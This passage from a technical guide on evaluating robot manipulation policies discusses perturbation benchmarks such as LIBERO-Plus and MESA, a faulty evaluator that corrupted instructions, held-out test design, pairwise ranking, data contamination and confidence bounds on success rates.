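| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
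| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced success the most. Averaged over all ten policies, success was about 28% after a camera change and 31% after a pose change, compared with 51% for image noise and between 61% and 68% for the other four changes.

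A wrist camera helps with camera changes because the benchmark moves only the fixed camera. It doesn't help with a new starting pose, where a policy without one did slightly better.

This ranking depends on how large the designers made each change. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or around the scene within cones of up to 75°. To a person, a 75° move is a much bigger change than a repainted wall, and a benchmark that moved the camera by only 5° might have ranked the changes differently. The scores show how policies perform within these ranges, but they don't show that cameras matter more than lighting in general.

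Averages within one kind of change can also mislead. The layout tests combine adding objects and moving the target. For five of the policies, including π0, adding objects made little difference but moving the target caused a large drop, which a single layout score of 70% doesn't show.

#### Filtering and difficulty levels

The designers started with 14,000 changed tasks and removed those that all or most of their test models solved, which left 10,030. A score on the remaining tasks therefore underestimates how often a policy would succeed on changes picked at random, although the effect seems small. For OpenVLA-OFT, the removal and rebalancing moved the score for each of the seven kinds of change by about five points at most, and raised two of the scores.

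They then sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four models succeeded, from level 1, which all four solved, to level 5, which none did. These levels are useful for finding hard tasks, but they are a poor measure of the size of a change. OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA define the levels, so their success must be 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5 in the runs that set them. Their success would fall across the levels even if difficulty were unrelated to the size of the change. An evaluator who wants a curve should plot success against the physical size of the change, in centimetres or degrees.

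#### Training on similar changes

The LIBERO-Plus team also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 generated trajectories with changed conditions. The model's overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The gain was largest for camera changes, from 55.6% to 92.8%.

The new trajectories replay the actions from LIBERO's original demonstrations in altered scenes, with camera angles only 5° from the test angles. None of them change the arm's starting pose, and success on that kind of change rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The policy improved mostly where its training conditions had moved closer to the test. Training on such data is a good way to build a robust policy if the evaluator knows which conditions to expect, but the improvement is weak evidence that the policy would cope with a kind of change missing from the new data.

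#### Two changes at once

Real scenes rarely differ from the demonstrations in only one way, so the team also applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 trials for each case. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of how two changes interact, a covariance among successful trials, has the same sign as

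s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁.

If two changes to the test conditions acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by its own factor. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 76% with a noisy image. Under independence, it would succeed 0.60 × 0.76 / 0.95 = 48% of the time with both changes.

The measure was consistently negative, so pairs of changes lowered performance more than the separate results predict. An evaluator therefore can't estimate performance in a cluttered, dim kitchen by multiplying the scores for clutter and for dim light, and has to test the two conditions together.

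### A fault in the test itself

The released LIBERO-Plus evaluator had a bug that affected most of its results. It built each instruction from the name of the task's file, which included the settings of the change. For example, a policy received "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it table 19", where "table 19" should not have appeared. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *La-JEPA*, counted corrupted instructions in 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks, all but the 1,537 that test wording on purpose.

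Most of the tests therefore changed two things at once. A lighting test, for example, measured how well the policy coped with both new lighting and meaningless text at the end of its instruction. Stray text can greatly reduce performance, as SmolVLA's collapse after two added words showed.

Clémente and colleagues restored the original instructions and tested 12 policies both ways. The table shows seven of them. Several are *world-action models*, which learn to predict future images or image features as well as actions.

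| Policy | Released instructions | Corrected instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 70.8% | +19.3 |
| LeapBot-WA | 71.7% | 79.7% | +8.1 |
| La-JEPA S | 80.0% | 86.3% | +6.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8% | 84.9% | +4.1 |
| La-JEPA L | 84.1% | 88.0% | +3.9 |
| π0.5 | 84.3% | 85.7% | +1.4 |
| NowWAM | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.0 |

NowWAM beat La-JEPA L by two points with the released instructions but lost by nearly two with the corrected ones. Part of the original ranking therefore reflected how sensitive each policy was to stray text.

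The correction moved La-JEPA, Clémente and colleagues' own policy, to first place. But in *GenPA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently confirmed the fault, with the same count of 8,493, and rescored six released policies after removing the stray text. Four of the six also appear in Clémente and colleagues' comparison, and the two sets of scores differ by at most two points despite different time limits.

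Deng and colleagues' scores still support the claim that changes to the arm's starting pose and the camera hurt policies most, even after the correction. Of the seven policies they tested, including their own, GenPA, the starting pose was the hardest change for five and the camera was the hardest for the other two, π0.5 and Fast-WAM.

The finding that wording matters little is less secure. In the original results, rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven changes. But if those results came from the faulty evaluator, the other six changes also altered the wording, which made rewording look mild by comparison.

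Correcting the instructions was not easy either. The developers of another policy, Flex-π, noticed the same fault and replaced the instructions with the benchmark's written task annotations. These are clean sentences, but Clémente and colleagues found that only 2,351 of the 8,493 exactly match instructions in the training data. Most tests therefore still used wording that differed from the training data, though it was less strange than before.

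Two habits would catch a fault like this. The first is to save and read the exact inputs the policy receives in a few rollouts of every kind. The second is to run a control with the size of the change set to zero. If the evaluator had run Fast-WAM through the lighting test code without changing the lighting, its score would probably have fallen well below the 97.6% it gets on standard LIBERO, and the lighting could not have been the cause.

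### Graded difficulty in LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Gen

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add changes cumulatively over five levels, so level 5 contains all of them. They also supply 2,520 new training demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, recorded by people steering the simulated robot with a virtual-reality headset. Each scene supports six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO, so a policy can't infer its task from the scene alone.

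They fine-tuned five policies on this data and ran ten trials per test task. The last column gives results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Plus data instead.

| Level | What it adds | Average of five | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 39.4% | 65.2% | 29.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6% | 53.2% | 17.6% | 0.6% |
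| 3 | Swapped positions, extra objects | 17.0% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | New colours, sizes, textures and objects | 11.5% | 24.1% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

These scores separate the policies much better than LIBERO's, which are nearly all above 90%. However, they are low even at level 1. This may reflect too little training data as much as any weakness in handling small shifts, since the training set has 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks, or about four per task, while LIBERO supplies 50 per task.

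The time limit may contribute too. Wang and colleagues stop a rollout after 1.1 times the average human completion time, so that policies can't succeed by trial and error. When they varied the limit, success rose substantially between 1.0 and 1.1 times that average and levelled off beyond 1.3.

When baselines differ this much, drops in percentage points can mislead. Rewording at level 5 removed 28% of the remaining successes, about the same proportion as the 25% removed by the larger shifts at level 2. Wang and colleagues call the effect of rewording modest because the average fell 3.3 points from level 4 to level 5, compared with 9.8 points from level 1 to level 2. The largest proportional loss, 43%, came at level 3, where objects swapped places.

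The cumulative design resembles real use, where many things differ at once, but it measures each change only in combination with all the earlier ones. Level 5 results therefore can't show how a policy copes with reworded instructions in a familiar scene.

The near-zero scores in the last column are weaker evidence against LIBERO-Plus's data than they look. Wang and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Plus contains over 20,000 trajectories, about eight times as many as their own dataset, and conclude that variety matters more than quantity. They may be right, but this comparison doesn't isolate variety. LIBERO-X builds its tests from its own training scenes, so level 1 is a small shift for a policy trained on them, but most of the tasks are unfamiliar to a policy trained on LIBERO-Plus. A fair test of variety would train two policies on the same tasks, one with similar trajectories and one with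 diverse trajectories.

LIBERO-Gen groups changes by how they relate to the training data, rather than by size or number. The ICML 2026 paper *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduced it with three tiers of tests, called *in-distribution*, *compositional* and *domain*. A compositional test combines familiar elements in a new way, like the untested pairs of placement and lighting in the section on coverage. The best policy, π0.5, scored 64.0% on spatial combinations but only 21.2% on task combinations.

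This grouping makes a failure easier to interpret. A policy that fails in-distribution hasn't learned its training tasks. One that fails only on new combinations has learned the parts but not how to recombine them, so adding demonstrations of some of the missing combinations may help.

### Can anything solve the changed tasks?

A score of zero is evidence about a policy only if the task is possible. Zhou and colleagues designed their changes to keep every task feasible, but that doesn't prove each one can be done. An object could be just out of reach, and every cloned policy would then fail for a reason unrelated to its training.

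*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a technical report from October, describes a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controls robots as an agent. The model looks at the camera images, issues one or more movement commands, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. It received no further training on any of the tasks.

Before the tests, the model studied the training demonstrations for each task and wrote a package of notes, reference motions and small programs. For LIBERO-PRO, the package was mostly written strategies and advice on recovering from errors, which the model had gathered by exploring. The team then froze the package, and each test rollout began in a new session with no memory of the others.

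On LIBERO-PRO, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 786 of 800 rollouts (98.3%) within the standard step limit and in 794 (99.3%) with up to ten times as many steps. The tasks it solved are possible, nearly all of them within the standard limit, so the limit can't explain why cloned policies collapse.

#### What this shows about cloned policies

The result also shows that it is possible to succeed when objects move, despite LIBERO's narrow demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra had access to the same demonstrations, but it also had its general training and could notice a failed grasp and try again. The comparison doesn't show which of these a cloned policy lacks, or that behaviour cloning can't produce a policy that copes with moved objects.

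Another of the team's experiments suggests that cloned policies can be more useful than their scores imply. On a harder simulated benchmark called RoboDojo, the team combined GPT-6 Astra with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the benchmark:

| Controller | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| π0.5 proposes motions, GPT-6 Astra reviews them | 25.8% |
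| GPT-6 Astra with its prepared package | 29.7% |
| Package and reviewed proposals from π0.5 | 54.2% |

π0.5 almost never finished a task by itself, but its proposals added about ten points to GPT-6 Astra's success without the package and 24 points with it. Its motions must often have been good enough to use, even though it couldn't tell when to change course. When the general model only set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out unsupervised, success was 5.8%, no better than π0.5 alone. The most useful part seems to have been checking each motion before the robot executed it.

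GPT-6 Astra also depends on how well the demonstrations cover the test. Its prepared package raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% on four simulated humanoid tasks, where the demonstrations were close to the test. Its success in the RoboDojo benchmark was lowest on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own. The team concludes that Astra's packages transfer poorly to tasks it did not prepare for.

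It is also slow. On LIBERO-Long++, a benchmark of longer tasks where it succeeds more than 97% of the time, one rollout took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost roughly a dollar. Clémente and colleagues timed π0.5 at 72 milliseconds per action chunk. The step limit counts only the robot's movements, so the simulation pauses while the model computes its next action. Outside simulation, a rolling cup or a conveyor belt would keep moving during that time.

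#### The same model on physical robots

The team also ran GPT-6 Astra on eight physical robots. There it had no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits, camera positions and, on some robots, where to grasp. Each attempt normally had a 60-minute limit, and a person judged whether it succeeded.

| Physical task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
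| Folding cloth, on one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding and reaching things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

On real robots, the model did almost as well as its 99.3% in simulation on rigid pick-and-place, the kind of task that dominates LIBERO-PRO, though 18 attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Its failures were on tasks involving cloth, precise contact or long sequences of actions.

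The comparison can't separate the causes of those failures, because the physical tests differed from the simulated ones in their tasks, physics and lack of demonstrations. Extra attempts, which helped greatly in some simulated benchmarks, were also harder to use on real hardware, where safety limits and wear restrict how often a robot can try again.

LIBERO's tasks include no plugs or cloth. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, positions, wording and surroundings of those tasks, so its scores could not have shown that the model would fail to insert a plug, however large the changes were.

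## How to test on objects, places and tasks kept out of training

In a held-out test, the designer chooses what to leave out of the training data before training begins, whereas a perturbation test changes a task the policy was trained on. If no demonstration contains a beet, a test with beets shows how the policy handles an object it wasn't trained on.

The design has three steps:

1. Fix the training set and record what it contains.
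2. Build several test sets, each of which withholds one thing, such as part of the table, a particular peach or a whole category of object.
3. Test the policy on familiar versions of the same tasks, so that the withheld thing is the only difference between the two scores.

### Five test sets from one training set

*MESA*, the simulated benchmark with the random-instruction check, follows this design. Its single-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of 70 tasks such as "put the lemon on the plate". The researchers recorded 1,125 demonstrations by hand, and software generated the training set by fitting each recorded motion to new object positions, much as MT3 does when it runs. Because the designers specify every scene, they know exactly which objects and positions the data include.

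Each training and test scene has its own extra objects. The designers choose them so that other trained tasks are also possible there, and the policy therefore has to use the instruction to select the right task.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on this training set and ran 50 rollouts per task:

| Test set | Tasks | What it withholds | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 70 | Only the exact scenes | 62.8% |
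| New regions | 10 | One half of the table, for the target object | 68.6% |
| New instances | 20 | Particular objects, such as one model of a peach | 55.4% |
| New combinations | 20 | Pairings and sequences of trained steps | 46.7% |
| New categories | 20 | Whole kinds of object, such as beets | 26.4% |

Read at face value, the table shows π0.5 doing better where it has never seen the target object than where it has.

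### Matched tasks

The new-region score is higher because its task list is easier. In the familiar set, for example, π0.5 succeeds 16% of the time at putting a plate in the dish drainer and 20% of the time at putting a mushroom in the bottom drawer. Neither is among the ten new-region tasks, most of which involve a tomato or a water bottle.

The familiar set does contain the same ten tasks with the target in the trained half of the table. Averaging the per-task scores over those ten gives a fair comparison:

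| Policy | All 70 familiar tasks | The ten matched familiar tasks | The same ten, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 73.0% | 68.6% |
| π0-FAST | 46.5% | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 64.6% | 42.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25.0% | 46.0% | 23.2% |

Measured against the matched column, π0 and GR00T N1.6 each lose about 22 percentage points in the new region, which is a third of π0's successes and half of GR00T's. Without that column, they would seem to lose only a point or two. π0.5 loses four points, which could be chance with 500 rollouts on each side.

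The same comparison for new instances shows π0.5 falling from 64.7% to 55.4% on the 20 tasks concerned.

π0.5's small loss in the new region contrasts with its results on LIBERO-PRO, where moving the objects cut its success to 38% or less. The likeliest reason is the training data. LIBERO-Object's demonstrations keep the target almost still, while MESA scatters it over an area of about 35 by 40 cm in these ten tasks. By default the benchmark uses the whole table, so demonstrations of other tasks probably include reaches into the withheld half. What the test withholds, then, is the pairing of this object with that region. This is still a useful thing to test, but it's easier than reaching somewhere the arm has never been.

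A policy can recall a motion in a scene it has never seen, so unique starting images don't rule out memorised reaches. The MESA team gives those unique images as the reason memorisation alone can't solve the benchmark. With 100 demonstrations scattered at random over 35 by 40 cm, the nearest one is on average about 1.9 cm from a new position in the same region. A recalled reach would often be close enough to grasp a tomato, if the policy could tell the tomato from the other objects. The familiar set is therefore mostly a test of finding the right object, and the other four sets are better tests of generalisation.

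#### Matching in the two-armed version

MESA also has a version for a two-armed robot, with 57 training tasks. Its spatial test changes which arm has to act. In pick-and-place tasks, the object and the destination can each be on the left or the right, which makes four arrangements. The demonstrations of each task cover three of these, and the test uses the fourth.

π0.5 again scores higher on this test (70.5%) than on the familiar tasks (68.7%), and again the task lists differ. Only 3 of the 38 test tasks involve opening or closing something, compared with 13 of the 57 familiar ones. Comparing each type of task with its familiar counterpart shows where the loss is:

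| Type of task | Matched tasks | Familiar arrangement | Withheld arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing | 27 | 87.7% | 81.6% |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 8 | 61.3% | 55.8% |
| Opening or closing a cabinet | 3 | 40.0% | 10.0% |

The match isn't perfect, because in some picking tasks one arm is enough for the familiar arrangement but the withheld arrangement needs both. Part of that six-point drop may therefore come from extra difficulty. Three cabinet tasks are also a very small sample, though MESA reports the same pattern in most of the other policies.

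### What an average over combinations hides

The new-combination set has no matched familiar tasks, because a combination is either in the training data or not. An evaluator can still compare performance on a combination with performance on its parts.

Twelve of the 20 tasks pair a familiar object with a familiar destination for the first time, such as putting the apple on the plate. π0.5 averages 65% success on these, about the same as on the familiar tasks. The other eight need a longer sequence of actions than any demonstration. π0.5 averages 33% on the four that involve opening something, putting an object in and closing it, and 4.5% on the four that involve moving two objects.

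One of those four is "put the fish and garlic in the pan". π0.5 succeeded 72% of the time with the fish alone and 78% with the garlic alone. If the two steps were independent, it would complete both about 0.72 × 0.78 = 56% of the time, but it failed the combined task in all 50 rollouts.

The most likely cause is a gap in the demonstrations, as it may have been for the joined stove tasks on LIBERO-PRO. Every MESA demonstration of a placing task ends after one object, so none of them includes the arm starting again with something already in the pan. The 46.7% score combines a skill π0.5 mostly has with one it almost entirely lacks. More pairings of objects and destinations would do little for the longer tasks, but a modest number of two-object demonstrations might help a lot.

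### What more varied training data add

Because the tests are fixed, researchers can alter the training data and see which scores change. The MESA team doubled the training set by adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 other tasks, none of which overlapped with the tests. π0's success rate in new regions rose from 42.2% to 54.4%, but its success rate on new categories fell from 11.6% to 8.7%. π0.5 did not improve on any test, and its success rate on the familiar tasks fell by almost four percentage points.

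This result is some evidence against the idea that more variety always helps, which the results of Lin, Hu and colleagues and the thousand-task experiments seemed to support. But the team kept the number of training steps the same, so the policies saw each original demonstration about half as often. The added tasks also reused the same verbs with other objects, which may be less useful than adding new rooms or motions.

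### Two policies at the extremes

The MESA team also trained a diffusion policy from scratch, with about 80 million parameters. The policy succeeded 90.7% of the time on LIBERO-90, in line with results elsewhere, so the code worked. But it succeeded 1.6% of the time on MESA's familiar tasks and averaged 1.1% over all five test sets.

The policy did no better on the tasks it trained on, so this gap is not a failure to generalise to withheld conditions. When the team trained it on one task, putting a lime in a bowl, it did reasonably well with 1,000 demonstrations and much worse with 100. With 100 demonstrations and other tasks in the training set, its success rate fell to zero. The team suspects that the policy's language input is too weak to match words to objects when the objects change in every scene. A high score on LIBERO-90 did not predict this, because scenes there change much less.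 Held-out testing is also of limited use here, because a policy that scores 1.6% on familiar tasks can hardly score much lower on new ones, and its other scores carry almost no information about generalisation.

The second policy was GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model given no demonstrations or MESA training data. It received camera images and the positions of the arms, and controlled the two-armed robot through a tool that moves the hands. Over ten rollouts per task, it scored 41.2% on the familiar tasks and 52.4% on new categories.

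The model was trained on neither set, so any difference between its two scores should come from the difficulty of the tasks. That makes the model a useful control for the other policies, once the comparison accounts for the mix of tasks. The new-category set has proportionally more picking and placing, which is easier, so the middle row below weights each policy's familiar score for each type of task by the new-category mix.

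| | π0.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Familiar tasks, in the new-category mix | 72.0% | 45.5% |
| New categories | 18.6% | 52.4% |

The model's remaining seven-point gain could be due to chance, since there were only 170 rollouts on new categories. The new objects are probably not much harder to handle, so difficulty can't explain π0.5's drop from 72% to 19%.

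The model succeeded in only 26.5% of the familiar handovers and 13.1% of the tasks with cabinets and boxes, and computing typically took 13 times as long as the robot's movements. It therefore can't replace a cloned policy here.

### Choosing what to withhold

A test designer can withhold almost anything, so a list of the possibilities helps. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes into visual, semantic and behavioural ones, and combinations of these. For each change, an evaluator can ask whether it alters the camera images, the meaning or wording of the instruction, or the motion the robot should make.

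| Change to "put the cup in the right side of the drainer" | Image | Instruction | Motion | MESA test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wallpaper | yes | no | no | none |
| "Place the mug in the rack on the right" | no | yes | no | none |
| Cup on the other half of the table | yes | no | yes | New regions |
| Taller cup with a thin handle | yes | no | yes | New instances |
| "Put the cup in the left side" | no | yes | yes | New combinations |
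| A thermos instead of a cup | yes | yes | yes | New categories |

The last column shows what each benchmark leaves out. MESA, for example, has no test set that changes only the visuals or only the wording of the instructions. Its designers limited the variety of rooms and camera positions to reduce the compute needed for training. A team whose robot will work under changing light would need to add a lighting test or use a benchmark that has one, such as LIBERO-Plus.

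The fifth row comes from MESA, where the training data contain only the right side for a cup. π0.5 succeeded 62% of the time on the right and 34% on the left, although the image doesn't show which side to use.

The taxonomy's tests found that the policies of early 2025 struggled with most kinds of change. They did better on purely visual changes than on behavioural ones, except when the camera viewpoint changed, and were mostly weak on semantic changes despite containing language models. The paper recommends spending less effort on visual tests, apart from viewpoint, and more on behavioural ones. The corrected LIBERO-Plus results are consistent with this, since changes to the starting pose and the camera hurt newer policies most. For semantic changes, the paper bases priority on where the robot will work. For example, a home robot needs the rewording test, but a factory robot with ten fixed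 commands doesn't.

### Letting evaluators choose the conditions

Held-out sets contain only what their designers thought of. The alternative is to draw test conditions from the real world, as *RoboArena* (2025) does. Evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and scenes, using the same type of robot arm. In each comparison, an evaluator sets up a scene, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better.

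The results are wins and losses, so a formula has to turn them into a ranking. Elo ratings, which come from chess, assume that policy A with rating R_A beats policy B with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by the same amount. The change is larger when the result was unexpected. The *Bradley–Terry model* uses the same kind of formula but fits all the ratings at once to make the recorded results as likely as possible, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter.

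*MESA* lists RoboArena ratings of 1,594 for π0.5, 1,564 for π0-FAST and 1,449 for π0. By the formula, π0.5 should beat π0 about 70% of the time and π0-FAST about 54% of the time. The ratings also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared directly. If A beats B three times as often as it loses to B, and B beats C twice as often as it loses to C, then A should beat C six times as often as it loses, or about 86% of the time.

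That prediction assumes a single scale of quality. If a policy is good at wiping but bad with drawers, its rating depends on which tasks the evaluators happened to choose. *RoboArena* therefore added a ranking method that accounts for the task, and found it more accurate than Elo or Bradley–Terry.

To check the rankings, the researchers ran every policy on every task and used the result as the reference. Rankings from 612 pairwise comparisons matched it better than rankings from conventional evaluations, which use a few tasks in a few places. This is good evidence that variety in the test matters more than standardisation for ranking general-purpose policies. It doesn't show that open-ended choice works better than an equally varied fixed list.

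RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own tasks, which adds variety but makes its results harder to explain. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that this makes controlled experiments on a single factor difficult. The ratings also show only which policy is better, so the top-rated policy could still fail most of its trials. They don't show whether a policy lost points on unfamiliar objects or on hard grasps.

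MESA can answer that second question, but its results depend on its designers' choices. The two rankings agree on the four single-arm policies they share, except that they swap π0 and a version of π0 without robot pretraining. Four policies are too few to show that the rankings generally agree. A team with time for both could use open comparisons to decide which policy to work on and held-out sets to find out what that policy lacks.

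### Homes that the robot has never entered

For a household robot, the most realistic held-out condition is a new home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out that every home has different objects in different places, so even a simple task in a new home tests generalisation.

Brett Adcock (2026), founder of the humanoid-robot company Figure, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was doing tasks in them without any new training. The results are Figure's own. Chinese technology outlets reported them in detail, with 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describing the procedure and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) giving the counts:

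| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, bed covered | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |

In total, 237 of 420 trials succeeded, or 56%. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each task and counted a trial as a failure if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind.

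Figure describes the test as zero-shot, which usually means without any training on the task. Here it means that the robot had not been trained in these homes or with these objects. Figure had trained it on all three tasks in other places.

The scoring was strict because a trial succeeded only if the robot folded all four towels. If the towels were independent, a 62% success rate on all four would mean folding each one correctly about 89% of the time. The equivalent for the toys is about 94% per toy. Sunday Robotics, a competitor, reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding laundry, but each attempt was a single garment. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, which is still well ahead of 62%, though Sunday's figure doesn't come from the same 30 homes.

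Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, called the results evidence that imitation learning doesn't generalise, since a system that generalises should work in a new place every time. Zhao's point is fair, but Ensslen's definition merges generalisation with reliability. A robot that makes 67% of beds in homes it has never entered has generalised to some degree. Its failures might come from the unfamiliar homes, or it might fail just as often in a familiar one.

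Figure's results don't include the same policy's success rate in the homes where the company collected its task data, which would be the equivalent of MESA's matched tasks. The closest comparison is with the previous model, Helix 02, which was tested in the place where it had trained. The new model reached a similar success rate with half as much task data. That is encouraging, but the two policies differ in other ways besides where they were tested.

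Figure ran one well-controlled comparison. It trained a second policy with the same design on the same task data, but started from random weights instead of pretraining on Index, the company's large collection of recordings of people. This policy succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with 56% for the pretrained one, which is strong evidence that the pretraining helped. The comparison doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining.

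### Separating practice from testing

A simulator can provide new rooms more cheaply. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. A model practises each task five times, in five different scenes, writing notes and code as it goes. It keeps only those files, then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, such as a different melody to play on a toy piano. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files, so nothing the model learns in one test scene can help in the next.

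GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished the laundry task with any items in the machine.

These models are not cloned policies, but the design would suit one. A team could train a policy on demonstrations from some rooms and test it in rooms that a program generates afterwards. However, evaluators would no longer be able to read a model's notes to see whether it wrote down a general method or the coordinates of a particular shelf, because nobody can read a cloned policy's weights that way.

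### Was it really absent?

All these designs depend on the withheld object, place or task being absent from training. MESA can guarantee this for its 7,000 demonstrations. It does not build on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, partly because DROID's coverage is too unclear to confirm that any given test condition is missing from it.

The guarantee covers only fine-tuning. π0.5 had already been pretrained on a large amount of robot data and uses a pretrained vision-language network, and beets may well have appeared in the training data for both. MESA allows this overlap on purpose, because its new-category set is meant to test whether a policy can use what it learned elsewhere. A success on that set could reflect transfer from pretraining or generalisation beyond it, and the score can't separate the two. A failure is easier to interpret, because if π0.5 has seen plenty of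 beets and still can't put one in a pot, exposure to the object was not enough.

Figure's test shows how hard it gets to keep test objects and tasks out of training as the data grows. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects did not appear in the task data. For Index, the company reports only that no test task made up more than 1.90% of the recordings. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 50,400 hours a day. If the percentage refers to time, 1.90% of a single day's recordings would be about 960 hours of one task, such as folding towels. The robot may therefore have had a great deal of exposure to the tasks, though this doesn't undermine the claim that the homes were new.

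Checking a random sample of the data doesn't prove that an object is absent either, because the sample can miss rare things. If 1,000 random clips contain no beets, we can say with 95% confidence only that beets appear in at most about 0.3% of clips. In one day of Index recordings, 0.3% would be 150 hours.

Evaluators have better options than searching. They can test on things that didn't exist when the training data were collected, such as newly made objects. MESA replaces many familiar objects with AI-generated models for its new-instance tests. Evaluators can also train the same policy without the pretraining, as Figure did, and report both scores. The difference measures how much the pretraining contributed, but not whether it contributed because it included the test objects.

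Keeping a test condition out of training does not show that it is far from the training data. A towel made last week may be nearly identical to a thousand towels in the recordings. A careful report would therefore state which data the condition is missing from (for example, "absent from the fine-tuning demonstrations") and describe the most similar thing in those data.

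## How many trials a claim needs

Most tests on real robots are small, usually 10 to 60 rollouts per setting according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). A success rate from so few rollouts can be far from the policy's true rate, but an evaluator can calculate the likely error in advance and work out how many rollouts a claim needs.

### What ten out of ten rules out

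Suppose a policy succeeds in ten rollouts out of ten. If its true success rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the probability of that result is p¹⁰. For a policy that fails one time in ten, this is 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, so a perfect score would be no surprise. The *95% lower bound* is the value of p at which the result becomes only 5% likely:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.741.

After ten straight successes, the strongest claim an evaluator can make at 95% confidence is therefore that the true success rate is at least 74%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that an evaluator who computes bounds this way in many tests will overstate the true rate in at most 5% of them.

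If a policy succeeds in all 20 rollouts, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. To claim a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the evaluator needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 successes in a row, or 93 rollouts if one fails. Claiming at least 99% takes 299 straight successes.

The *Clopper–Pearson* method extends this reasoning to results that include both successes and failures. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which k or more successes in n rollouts would have a 5% chance. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end, so for ten successes in ten rollouts its lower bound is 69% instead of 74%. A report should therefore state which of the two it gives.

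The *Wilson* interval contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95%. A common shortcut puts p̂ under the square root instead of p. After ten successes in ten, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail.

| Result | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided 95% | Wilson, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% |
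| 14 of 20 | 46–88% | 48–85% |
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% | 70–97% |
| 450 of 500 | 87–92% | 87–92% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true success rate at least 95% of the time and are often wider than they need to be. Wilson intervals are narrower and contain it about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates. With 500 rollouts, the two intervals are nearly the same.

### Comparing two policies

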